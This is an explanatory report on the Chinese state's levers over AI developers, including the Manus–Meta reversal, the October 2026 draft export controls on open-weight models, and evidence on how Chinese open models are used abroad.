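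Chen is an environmental scientist who ran Tsinghua University before he went into city government. He became Shanghai's leader in October 2022, about a month before ChatGPT appeared. Local investors nicknamed him "the headmaster" because he promoted start-ups founded by Tsinghua graduates. One Reuters source said that nearly every AI company in the city had sought his help to meet investors or show its technology at industry events. Yin Qi, StepFun's chairman since January, studied computer science at Tsinghua, though that alone doesn't show that Chen did him any favours.

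China's securities regulator is now reviewing technology investments linked to Chen, including those of the $2.2 billion Shanghai Future Industries Fund. The fund belongs to Shanghai State-owned Capital Investment, the city's main state investor, which managed 41 funds worth more than 300 billion yuan ($45 billion) in August. Government records show that this parent company supported both StepFun and Infinigence, but they don't establish that the fund itself owns shares in either.

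It is also unclear whether regulators told the two companies to stop or the companies chose to wait. StepFun had other reasons to delay, since it still had to move its parent company to China and the regulator had slowed approvals for AI companies since September. But both companies stopped soon after the announcement about Chen and had support from the same city investor, so the investigation probably affected the decision.

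StepFun probably has enough money to wait. According to 鉅亨網's *階躍星辰衝刺港股「大模型第三股」* (2026), in May it was about to close a funding round of nearly $2.5 billion that included Tencent and Hong Kong's government investment company and would bring its total for the year to more than 20 billion yuan. A long delay would hurt investors who want to sell their shares more than the company's research. Two of Reuters' sources said some of the investment delays in Shanghai may ease once the city has a new party secretary.

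### Party committees

The Communist Party has a legal right to organise inside private companies. Article 18 of the Company Law, in the version in force since July 2024, provides for party organisations and requires companies to provide the conditions they need to operate. The party's charter requires a branch wherever at least three full members work. A large AI developer will easily pass that threshold, and companies with many party members usually have a party committee.

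The committee's formal powers depend on who owns the company. In a state-owned company, Article 170 gives the party organisation a leading role, and the organisation discusses major management questions before the board decides them. In a private company, the party charter gives the committee the weaker task of guiding and supervising the company's compliance with the law. The committee also leads the trade union and looks after workers' interests. Neither text gives a private company's party committee a vote on the board or a veto over the company's products.

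A party committee can have influence that the law doesn't mention. Its secretary is often a senior manager, who can raise the party's concerns in ordinary meetings and speak to officials on the company's behalf. That makes it hard to tell a party decision from a management decision.

ByteDance is the best-known example of party work at a company that now develops AI. In April 2018 regulators shut down its joke-sharing app, Neihan Duanzi. The founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised in public and promised to strengthen party-building and increase the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. The pressure came from the regulators, however, and Zhang announced the changes. There is no public record of a party committee at ByteDance, Alibaba, DeepSeek or any other frontier developer deciding which model to train, whether to publish its weights or whom to hire. The committees don't publish their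 minutes, so the lack of a record doesn't rule out such decisions.

### Golden shares

A golden share is a small state-held stake, often about 1 percent, that carries special rights such as a board seat or a veto. The CAC's 2017 rules on internet news provide for "special management shares" in qualifying news services but leave the details to later rules. The rights are usually set out in the issuing company's articles of association.

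In April 2021 a state-backed company bought 1 percent of a ByteDance subsidiary in Beijing that held licences for Douyin and the news app Toutiao. The buyer's owners included a fund that the CAC had set up. One of the subsidiary's three board seats went to the buyer, and Wu Shugang, an official with a background in internet regulation, filled it. ByteDance has said that it needed the arrangement to get a news licence in China and that the stake does not affect its business abroad.

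The Financial Times reported in January 2023 that another company connected to the CAC's fund had taken a 1 percent stake in Guangzhou Lujiao, a subsidiary in Alibaba's digital media business. An official from the fund joined the subsidiary's board. Neither deal gave the state a seat on the parent company's board, where directors approve spending on chips and research.

A board seat in a subsidiary can still be useful to the CAC. The director sees internal documents and can object before an app changes how it selects news or videos, while an outside regulator may learn of the change only after users do. That is a reasonable way to supervise a media business, but it gives the state little control over a model that researchers elsewhere in the group develop. Both stakes predate Doubao and Qwen, and there is no public record of either director intervening in the models' development.

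The national AI fund's small stake in DeepSeek carries votes, but the reported terms include no special rights, so it isn't a golden share in this sense.

### Guidance funds

A guidance fund is a government-financed fund meant to steer capital into favoured industries. A city usually puts in part of the money, seeks the rest from state companies, banks or private investors, and appoints a manager to choose the investments. The fund's power over a start-up comes mostly from its investment contract. Chinese investors often insist on a right to make the company or its founders buy back their shares if it fails to list by an agreed date. It isn't public whether StepFun's state backers have that right, but if they do, a halted listing could force the company or its founders to buy them out.

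By one count, China had more than 2,100 guidance funds with a combined target of over 11 trillion yuan ($1.6 trillion), according to IANS's *China tightens oversight of over $3 trillion private fund sector* (2026). The funds may not have raised that full amount, and they also support industries other than AI. The national AI fund is much smaller. It started in January 2025 with registered capital of about 60 billion yuan, so its 1 billion yuan investment in DeepSeek in June used less than 2 percent of that.

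Cities compete to attract technology companies. The property slump has cost them much of their income from land, and they hope that shares in start-ups will replace some of it. Zhipu, for example, won backing from three cities within a month. This competition means a start-up can survive a refusal from one city government.

The central government is less enthusiastic. By June 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, had issued guidelines for closer supervision of government investment funds, after local officials had put public money into start-ups without proper commercial checks. IANS reports that many of those officials lack a professional investor's expertise and tend to put too much into a few companies.

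The review in Shanghai adds a political risk to the financial one. Christopher Beddor, an analyst at the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics, told Reuters that when an official is brought down by corruption allegations, investigators examine every major project he was involved in. A start-up that accepted money from a city fund for good commercial reasons may have to explain the investment years later, after the official who supported it has left office.

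### Permission to list

The China Securities Regulatory Commission can delay a company's overseas listing without formally refusing it. The 2023 rules give it 20 working days to finish its review once the company's file is complete, but it can ask for more material or consult other ministries, and the time it spends waiting for answers doesn't count toward the limit.

The same rules list the grounds for blocking a listing, including a threat to national security, recent corruption offences by the company or its controlling shareholder, and an unfinished investigation of the company for suspected crimes or major violations. An investigation of a politician who supported the company isn't on the list. To hold up StepFun's listing because of Chen, the commission would have to rely on the broad national security ground or keep asking questions.

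A company can avoid the overseas procedure by listing in mainland China, as DeepSeek plans to do, but the commission supervises that market too. The Shanghai exchange examines the application, and the commission then registers the sale.

Officials also use listing rules to help AI companies. In July 2026 Shanghai announced new funds for technologies in which China depends on foreign suppliers, and said AI start-ups could list on the STAR Market before they made a profit (Nurmamat 2026, *Shanghai to launch ‘choke point’ tech funds, relax some pre-profit listing rules*). But four months later, the review of Chen's projects was making investors more cautious about companies the city had supported.

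### Limits on travel

The party-state can also stop people who know how to train AI models from going abroad. State employees in China have long needed permission for foreign trips, and many have to hand in their passports. Similar limits have reached private AI companies. In March 2025 The Information reported that some DeepSeek staff could no longer travel freely and that the hedge fund High-Flyer was holding their passports.

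Since early 2026, leading staff at AI companies have reportedly needed official approval to travel abroad. In late September, Bloomberg reported that relatives of some AI and chip specialists also needed permission, according to a Ukrainian summary, УНН's *Китай обмежив виїзд за кордон для родин фахівців зі ШІ* (2026). The stated aim was to prevent leaks of knowledge, but relatives don't usually know how a model works, so including them is more likely meant to make it harder for specialists to emigrate with their families. It isn't clear how many people this covers or which legal provision officials rely on.

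Since 2013, China's exit and entry law has allowed the authorities to stop citizens who may endanger national security or interests from leaving the country. New State Council rules, published in July 2026 and in force since 15 September, add more specific grounds. Officials can now impose exit bans on people they consider a danger to "industrial or technological security", and may also impose them on citizens who break the rules on importing or exporting technology. Those who engage in illegal activities abroad can be barred from leaving again for six months to three years after they return, as AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reported.

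These terms are broad enough to cover a researcher who takes unpublished training methods to a foreign employer, and might also cover one who discusses those methods too freely at a conference. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told AFP that outsiders will learn how China applies the rules only when there are cases. There is no publicly documented case yet under the September rules involving an AI developer's employee, and the best-known restriction on AI founders happened six months before the rules took effect.

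### How Beijing undid the Manus sale

Manus is an AI agent that can research a market or write code with little supervision. It became popular in 2025 and generally relied on other companies' models, so its developer was not a frontier developer. The Chinese engineers who built it at first worked for Butterfly Effect, a company in Beijing. In mid-2025 the business moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore, where it already had a registered company, and on 29 December it announced its sale to Meta. Press estimates of the price ranged from $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Meta promised that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would end its operations in China.

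On 8 January 2026 the Ministry of Commerce said it would examine whether the sale complied with Chinese rules on technology exports, data transfers, Chinese investment abroad and cross-border takeovers. In March the planning commission called Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of investment rules and then told them not to leave China, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026).

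The Standard's *China bars Manus co founders from leaving country amid Meta deal* reported that the two Manus co-founders could still travel within the country. The Wall Street Journal described the instruction as guidance rather than a formal exit ban. Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026) reported that a foreign ministry spokesman said he was unaware of any ban. The Ministry of Commerce gave a similar answer a week later. An informal instruction would explain both answers and would leave the founders without a written decision to challenge.

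On 27 April, the planning commission's office for reviewing foreign investment issued a formal one-sentence order that prohibited the foreign acquisition of the "Manus project" and told the parties to withdraw from it. The order didn't name Meta or give a reason, according to the Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). Zhou (2026) writes in *The Meta-Manus deal* that it was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in Chinese AI under the 2021 review rules.

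On paper an American company had bought a Singaporean one. A Chinese disputes lawyer, in an analysis published by the legal directory Chambers, reconstructs how Beijing could treat the sale as its business:

1. The Foreign Investment Law covers investment in China by foreigners "directly or indirectly".
2. The review rules cover deals that give a foreigner control of a business in important information technology or other key technologies.
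3. The Chinese engineers' early work in Beijing connected Manus to China. By referring to a "project" instead of a company, the order could treat the product, its developers and the move to Singapore as one continuous business.
4. If a deal that harms national security has already closed, the parties must sell the shares or assets and restore the earlier situation.

The law allows no appeal, but before a decision the parties can talk to officials, change the deal, withdraw from it or accept conditions. The lawyer therefore suspects that the order followed failed negotiations, but the published decision doesn't show whether any took place.

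Meta first said the purchase had complied fully with the law and it expected an appropriate resolution. By June it had cut Manus off from its data systems and told its staff to stop using the product. Stan (2026) reported in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* that the founders were looking for $1 billion to buy the business back. On 11 August Manus announced that it would become independent again and warned that some users might lose data, according to ChinaTechNews' *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

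Beijing had several ways to enforce the order. It had authority over the Chinese businesses connected to Manus, the founders were reportedly still in China, and Meta earns a lot from advertising by Chinese exporters. The public record doesn't show which of these mattered most. The founders' presence was surely important, because a company built around a small team is worth much less to a buyer if its leaders can't leave China.

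Three days before the order, Bloomberg reported that officials had told several private technology companies to refuse American money in funding rounds unless they had explicit approval, according to 鉅亨網. That guidance can't have been a complete ban in practice, since Zhipu opened a share sale to large American institutions in July. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, insisted in a commentary that the Manus decision did not prohibit AI companies from going abroad. Chinese developers still sell to foreign customers, but a founder can no longer assume that moving a Chinese-built company to Singapore will allow its sale to an American buyer.

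### Instruments of the state or bargaining partners?

Many American politicians treat private Chinese companies as instruments of the state. They often cite the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work. Others argue that the companies bargain with a divided state that needs their technology. Judging between these views requires separating what officials can do from what they are known to have done.

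| Lever | Formal power over a private company | Documented or reported use on AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Party committee | Guides and supervises; no board vote | No known decision about a model |
| Golden share | Usually a board seat in a subsidiary | Stakes at ByteDance and Alibaba; no known intervention in AI |
| Guidance fund | An investor's contractual rights | Money for start-ups, then a review of Shanghai's investments |
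| Listing approval | Can block or delay a listing | Moonshot moved its parent to China; no known order to StepFun |
| Travel limits | Can stop a citizen from leaving | Reported limits on Manus's founders and leading AI staff |
| Foreign investment review | Can ban or reverse a sale, without appeal | Forced Meta and Manus to separate |

The Manus case is the best evidence for the "instrument" view, because officials reversed a completed sale without having to explain themselves. But a company that simply carried out the state's wishes would not have moved to Singapore and sold itself to Meta. The founders evidently thought they could make that decision on their own, and Beijing intervened only afterward.

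DeepSeek's funding supports the bargaining view. State telecom companies and a state-backed broker wanted shares enough to accept them without voting rights, on terms the founder refused to discuss. The central government's complaints about local investment funds also show that different parts of the state often have different goals. Cities want jobs, tax revenue and a famous company, while ministries in Beijing worry about waste, debt and lost technology.

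StepFun fits neither view well. There is no evidence that it followed an instruction from Chen, and it had no obvious way to protect itself when investigators removed him. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Reuters that leading founders, investors and politicians often come from the same universities and professional circles, so an entire network becomes fragile when one political connection breaks.

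The bargaining view therefore explains everyday questions, such as who invests, on what terms and in which city, much better than it explains matters that Beijing treats as national security. In those cases the company cannot appeal, and its founders may be unable to leave the country. Most documented interventions block something, such as a sale, a foreign investment or a trip. Apart from the content rules that public chatbots must meet, there is much less evidence of officials telling private developers what to research. Companies may also avoid projects that they expect officials to dislike, but such caution is rarely documented.

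StepFun's next attempt to list should help show how much its supporters matter. If the company resumes the listing process soon after Shanghai gets a new party secretary, the investigation was probably the main obstacle. If it is still waiting after moving its parent company to China, the regulator's broader reluctance to approve AI listings is the more likely explanation.

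## Open weights: why companies release them and how Beijing began to control it

Until 2026, as far as outsiders can tell, Chinese developers decided for themselves whether to publish a model's weights. They had to file a chatbot before offering it to the Chinese public, but no published rule dealt specifically with putting weights online for foreigners to download. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce began requiring companies to register before releasing certain advanced models abroad, and proposed export controls that would require a licence.

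### What a developer gains

The simplest motive for releasing weights is attention. Justin Wong, an engineer at Moonshot, wrote on his blog in July 2025 that the company had opened Kimi K2 first of all for its reputation, because a closed K2 would have attracted much less discussion. He also cited free help from volunteers, who within a day of the release had adapted the model to Apple computers and produced a compressed version, which Moonshot didn't have the staff to do. He thought openness also kept the developers honest, because outsiders must be able to get good results from the weights alone.

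DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company lost little by publishing. He said a closed model gives only a temporary lead, and the lasting advantage is a team that knows how to make the next one. He added that engineers enjoy seeing others follow their work, which makes an open company attractive to them. Webster likewise thinks other start-ups learned from DeepSeek's fame that open release helps them find investors and staff. But that fame also helped rivals hire away some of DeepSeek's researchers.

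Open weights also reach customers who would never use a Chinese API. A European bank that refuses to send its records to a server in China, where the authorities could demand them, can run downloaded weights on its own machines instead.

Chinese developers have another reason to release weights that their American competitors mostly lack. Webster points out that limited access to chips makes it hard to serve users and train the next model at the same time. When a developer publishes the weights, other companies can serve users with their own chips.

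Alibaba and Huawei release free models partly to advertise their cloud services or chips. Alibaba and Baidu have both gone back to closed flagship models after opening earlier ones, and neither has treated openness as a principle. DeepSeek has been much more consistent about keeping its models open.

### What it gives up

Any company with enough hardware can sell access to an open model. Such a company has no training costs to recover, so it can charge little more than the cost of running the computers, and the developer has to keep its own price close to that. Microsoft and Amazon both offered DeepSeek's R1 to their cloud customers within about ten days of its release in January 2025, under a licence that did not require them to pay DeepSeek.

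The revenue a developer loses this way depends on whether it could have served those customers itself. A start-up that is short of chips, or whose foreign users would refuse to send data to China, loses less revenue than the host earns. Alibaba loses more because it has a large cloud business and could have hosted many of those customers.

Companies also cannot take back weights they have released. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its most advanced models, and the company switched them off for everyone in response, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. A developer that had published its weights could not have done this, and it cannot repair a dangerous flaw in the copies that people already have.

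### Free licences and conditional ones

A licence can recover some of what the developer gives up, but DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the material as long as they keep the copyright notice. DeepSeek also expressly allowed distillation, so a competitor could train its own model on R1's answers.

Moonshot added one condition to the MIT licence for Kimi K2. A product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the name "Kimi K2", but the company behind it owes no fee. Alibaba set stricter terms for its 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. A company whose product had more than 100 million monthly users needed a separate licence, for which Alibaba could charge. Alibaba's August 2026 plan to take a share of large users' revenue would have gone further.

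Such conditions affect few companies, but they include the big cloud providers and app makers that earn the most from someone else's model. The conditions also make a model less attractive than a rival model released under the plain MIT licence, so a developer can ask for payment only if its model is clearly better or the free alternatives disappear.

### From closed meetings to a draft list

The state's position developed over about six months. In May 2026 a group of Chinese legal experts discussed how to regulate open-source AI, and an official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary. The experts proposed a simple filing for basic tools and a security review for more advanced ones. Under their proposal, developers would have to keep the most sensitive frontier models inside China or not release them at all.

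Reuters reported in early July that the Ministry of Commerce had held meetings over the previous month with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai), and that the planning commission also attended. Two of Reuters' three sources said the participants discussed limits on foreign access to the most advanced models, both open and closed. One source said officials also talked about treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences and restricting who could fund AI start-ups. The limits might cover only future models, and it wasn't clear whether they would take effect.

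Two of the sources said officials feared that Anthropic's Mythos could exploit weaknesses in Chinese software and that Washington might use it against China. That fear could justify either restricting open weights, to keep China's own hacking tools secret, or allowing them, because sharing models helps Chinese companies catch up.

Xi Jinping addressed both concerns in Shanghai on 17 July, but his speech settled very little. He called for encouraging "open source and openness", a phrase that goes back to a government AI plan of 2017, before large language models existed. Some observers took this as a firm commitment to open weights, but Webster notes that Xi's next point was about awareness of risk and keeping AI secure and controllable, and that he ended by calling for better safeguards against losing control of it. Four days after the speech, the Financial Times reported that the ministry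 was still consulting AI and chip companies about export controls, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026).

As a result, on 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue that China has used since 2001 to ban or restrict technology exports. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports that 14 of the 40 would face a ban and 26 would need a licence. In 2020 the ministries added recommendation algorithms like TikTok's to the catalogue, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of the app.

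### Which models the draft covers

A large model would need an export licence if it met any one of three tests, according to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which goes through the draft's annex item by item:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

The computing test would probably apply to few current Chinese models. A common rule of thumb counts six calculations per active parameter for each token of training text. DeepSeek's V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, therefore needed about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, a thirtieth of the limit. A model with 100 billion active parameters would reach the limit only after training on some 170 trillion tokens.

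The size test covers more models. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) names Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max as models above 2 trillion parameters, though the draft names no models. The ranking test is the least predictable because a model in the top ten in October may have dropped out by December, so a company could avoid that test by waiting.

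*DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also require a licence for models trained on "important data", whatever their size, and ban exports of models trained on "core data". Chinese law uses "core data" for information that bears on national security, the backbone of the economy or major public interests. The draft would also ban the export of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for finding software vulnerabilities. It is unclear how officials would treat a general-purpose model that is good at either.

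### What counts as an export

The ministry's spokesman told Xinhua that the controls depend mainly on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. When a foreign customer uses an API, the weights stay with the developer. The ministry therefore puts API access outside the controls on model exports, along with websites, apps and small versions that run on a user's own device.

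| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells foreigners access by API, website or app | Not an export of model technology |
| Runs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Export; can get an automatic licence |
| Publishes the weights of a new restricted model | Export; can get an automatic licence |
| Installs a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Export; presumably needs an ordinary licence |
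| Exports a model trained on core data | Banned |
| Shares technology that is already public | Outside the controls |

The spokesman said that with an automatic licence, a company can export almost as soon as it reports the export. The last row of the table covers Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max despite their size, because their developers have already published the weights, but it would not cover their successors.

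The draft would thus make it easier to publish a restricted model's weights for anyone to download than to install the model for one foreign bank. This fits the ministry's stated wish to support open-source development, though it would be odd if the aim were to keep Chinese models away from foreigners. For now, ordinary licensing would matter most for closed models such as Qwen4-Max, which foreign customers can't download.

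### What DeepSeek and MiniMax registered

The ministry took comments on the draft list until 15 November and appears not to have published a final version by early December.

The Ministry of Commerce's announcement (商务部 2026) already requires companies to register on the ministry's website before they export anything on the draft list. This requirement runs from 16 October until the final list takes effect. It covers transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad, and changes that put the technology under a foreign owner's control, as Manus's sale to Meta did. It also covers exports that had begun but were not complete by 16 October. Companies must give details of themselves and the recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected value.

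A form like this suits a sale to one buyer much better than a free download, but DeepSeek and MiniMax have used the procedure. On 22 October the CCTV-linked account Yuyuan Tantian wrote that both had registered and had obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". Reuters described this as state approval in a story that AsiaOne published as *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026).

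"Approval" may be too strong a word. The announcement requires a company to register but doesn't mention a decision by the ministry, and Token Runner points out that registration is not a licence. The account's wording suggests that officials at least raised no objection. The registrations also don't show that any of the models met one of the tests, since a careful company might register anyway.

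MiniMax confirmed to the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had completed its registration. The registration covers some recent and some forthcoming models, according to 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026), so a company can register a model before releasing it. The founder of a start-up that sells to foreign businesses told the outlet that companies used to have to guess what the rules allowed and were often cautious as a result. For such companies, a clear procedure may be an improvement, even if it gives officials more control.

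### Will Beijing close the ecosystem?

Mark Witzke, who studies US-China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen in July that as open models approach the cyber and biological risks of Mythos, China may decide, as the US did, that such models are too dangerous to release, especially in open form. At the time of the closed meetings, Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* said Chinese open models were unlikely to disappear, but advised readers not to take future releases for granted. Chinese analysts quoted in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, said the new list would not impede technological exchange.

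Webster argued in August that Beijing had not yet decided. He doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a ban. The best models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity, and anyone who used one to organise opposition would still have to reach people through platforms that check identities and monitor users. He considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more plausible trigger, but thought they had not become one by August. He cited a US-British government analysis that found recent top Chinese models lagging significantly in offensive hacking.

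The October draft mostly supports Webster. Officials created a way to stop open releases, then offered automatic licences to the companies that want to make them. They could presumably end automatic licensing later without rewriting the whole list. Open releases have also continued, with Zhipu's GLM 5.3 and Tencent's Hy4 Flash both out by late November. But the lag that reassured Webster may not last, because open models have recently trailed closed ones in cybersecurity by only about half a year, and Anthropic announced Mythos in April.

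The final list should give the next indication of Beijing's intentions. If it keeps automatic licences for open releases, the government is still mainly monitoring them. If it drops those licences or extends the controls to API access, the government has moved towards the limits officials discussed in the summer. A more practical test will be whether the weights appear on time when a developer wants to publish a new model with more than 2 trillion parameters.

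A single closed model will be weak evidence of official pressure, since companies also have commercial reasons to withhold weights. Those reasons are enough to explain it if only Alibaba and ByteDance keep their flagships closed. If DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot all stopped publishing weights within a few months of each other, official pressure would be the more likely cause, whatever reasons they gave.

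## How Chinese open-weight models are used abroad

Nobody knows how many people outside China use Chinese open-weight models, because people can run downloaded copies without telling the developer. The evidence comes from websites that record part of the activity, such as the site where most people download models. Chinese models lead among open models in all of these sources, but the size of the lead varies widely from one source to another.

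### Downloads

The most quoted figures come from Hugging Face, which hosts more than 3 million public models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 major language models there and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads and American models had 723 million. Most of the Chinese downloads, 942 million, were of Alibaba's Qwen models. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* describes the uptake of Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot models at the start of 2026 as quite limited.

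A download here means any request for a model's files. An automated test that fetches the same model every night adds about 30 downloads a month, while a bank that copies a model once and runs it on a thousand machines adds one. Copies from other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, don't count.

The totals also count a download of a tiny model the same as a download of a huge one. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, which summarises Hugging Face's summer report, models with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83 percent of downloads where the size is known, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1 percent. One small tool for comparing texts had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, more than Lambert and Brand counted for all Chinese language models since late 2023. Lambert and Brand exclude such tools, but small models still dominate their data. In February 2026,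 six small Qwen3 models were downloaded about as often as all the models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

Estimates of China's share of open-weight model downloads vary widely. Hugging Face (2026) put it at 41 percent over the previous year. A Stanford analysis found 17.1 percent for the year to August 2025, just ahead of 15.8 percent for US developers, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. Chinese models were gaining quickly, so Hugging Face's later period explains part of the difference. Whether the estimates count models without a clear home country, which account for about half of all downloads, may explain more. Leaving those models out of the total would roughly double every country's share.

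### Models built on other models

A derivative is a model made from an existing one, for example by training it further on medical texts. Qwen had 151,448 derivatives on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, against 82,506 for Google's models, according to a passage of the summer report quoted by Constellation Research. By the end of November it had more than 170,000, according to *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (凤凰网科技, 2026). Alibaba claimed a much higher figure in August, more than 300,000, along with 3 billion downloads in six months, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). Alibaba may also be counting derivatives on other sites.

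Derivatives are better evidence of use than downloads, because making one requires someone to do something with the model. But many derivatives are only compressed copies or conversions to another file format, which add nothing to what the model can do. Lambert and Brand exclude the common kinds of these copies and conversions, and Qwen still accounted for 69 percent of the new derivatives they counted in February 2026.

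The same problem affects the summer report's claim that most American open models above 100 billion parameters released between January and July 2026 were derived from Chinese ones. That count includes conversions that the chip maker AMD uploaded so that large models would run well on its hardware. Nvidia, Thinking Machines Lab and Arcee AI all released large original models in the same period.

Derivative counts also depend on the uploader naming the parent model, and they miss every model that a company keeps private.

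### Traffic through routing services

OpenRouter gives developers one API for many models and passes each request to a company that runs the chosen model. It counts the tokens each model processes, which measures how much the models are used. In August 2026, seven of its ten most used models were Chinese open-weight models, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). On 3 August, DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests on OpenRouter, where Google had held first place for 51 weeks.

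Token counts are a poor measure of revenue. CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) points out that the most expensive developers charge 10 to 30 times as much per token. If American models handled a quarter of the tokens and Chinese models the rest, American models would still earn more than three times as much at ten times the price. Asplund, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimates that OpenRouter's own revenue per token fell by about 60 percent as Chinese models grew to more than half of its traffic.

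OpenRouter's customers are also unusual because they are developers who compare prices and can change models easily. Companies that buy Claude directly from Anthropic do not appear in its figures. At Vercel, a web hosting company that also routes AI requests, open models from all countries handled almost a third of requests in June 2026, according to 龙 in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. The Chinese open-weight share there must have been well below OpenRouter's. OpenRouter's totals also do not separate foreign users from Chinese ones, or copies of models hosted abroad from those on the Chinese developers' own servers in China.

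*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) looked at research papers that used a single family of models and found Qwen in 22 percent of them. Chinese families made up 60.5 percent of the open-weight choices. Researchers often need weights they can inspect and change, so these figures probably overstate how common Chinese models are in business. Mozilla's survey of developers found that open models reached finished products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones.

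Chinese models are clearly the most common starting point for people who want open weights, but the evidence that they lead in paid business use is much weaker.

### Kimi K3: who can run it and who gets paid

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and SiliconANGLE's *China's Moonshot throws down the gauntlet with Kimi K3* (2026) called it the world's largest open-weight model. The weights followed in late July. Stored at one byte each, the model's 2.8 trillion parameters fill the memory of 35 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. Compressing each parameter to half a byte reduces that to 18 chips, usually with some loss of quality. Volunteers had made compressed versions by the end of July, and software can spread such a model over several linked consumer machines. Running it this way is too slow and awkward for most businesses, which will use a copy that someone else runs.

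More than ten outside companies offered Moonshot's K3 by late August, according to 华尔街见闻's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*. They include Together AI, Fireworks, DigitalOcean, Modal, Baseten and DeepInfra. Some companies only resell access and forward requests to other companies' servers, while others download the weights and run them on their own chips. Together AI serves K3 from its own US infrastructure. DigitalOcean chose the hardware and adjusted the software itself, then checked the results against Moonshot's tests. Customers of these hosts can use K3 without sending text to Moonshot.

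K3's licence is mostly as permissive as the MIT licence. However, a company that sells access to models must sign a commercial agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over 12 months, as any large cloud provider does.

Reuters reported in late August that Moonshot was asking for up to 30 percent of Microsoft, Amazon and Google's revenue from services using its K3 model (China Economic Review, *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing*, 2026). If a cloud company charged Moonshot's own price of $15 per million output tokens, Moonshot would get up to $4.50 of that, and the cloud company would pay for the chips and electricity. The talks were at an early stage, and the companies had not yet settled which revenue to count, what usage data Moonshot would see or how to audit token counts. Some smaller cloud companies had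 already signed similar agreements.

The licence may explain why K3 has not become much cheaper at outside hosts, since a host that owes Moonshot a share of revenue has less room to undercut it. Together AI and Modal charged about the same as Moonshot, and DigitalOcean slightly less, although their costs must differ. There is no evidence that Moonshot set their prices.

### Western products with Chinese models inside

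Cursor, an American code editor, launched its Composer 2 model in March 2026 without naming the model it was built on. A user soon found a Kimi identifier in the software, and the company confirmed that it had used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor said the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model, and its own training for the rest. One of its founders admitted that leaving Kimi out of the announcement was a mistake. K2.5's public licence required large commercial products to display the model's name, but Cursor said it had complied because it used Kimi under a commercial arrangement with Fireworks. Cursor keeps Composer's weights private, so Hugging Face's count of Kimi derivatives does not include it.

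Some foreign companies have openly acknowledged using Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company's customer service agent relied heavily on Qwen, alongside models from other developers, because Qwen was good, fast and cheap. In February 2025, the search company Perplexity published R1 1776, its own version of DeepSeek's R1, naming the original model and explaining what it had changed.

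Cursor's case suggests that other companies use Chinese weights without saying so, though by its nature that is hard to count.

### What travels with the weights

Model weights are numbers and can't send data on their own. If a company runs a Chinese model on its own machines, the questions and answers stay there unless the surrounding software sends them elsewhere. Some models come with extra code, which a careful company will inspect, and an agent with internet access can leak data regardless of who trained the model. DeepSeek's app, by contrast, sends what users type to servers in China.

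A downloaded model also lacks the filters that its developer runs on its own servers, but it keeps whatever the developer trained into it, including the political caution that China's chatbot standard encourages.

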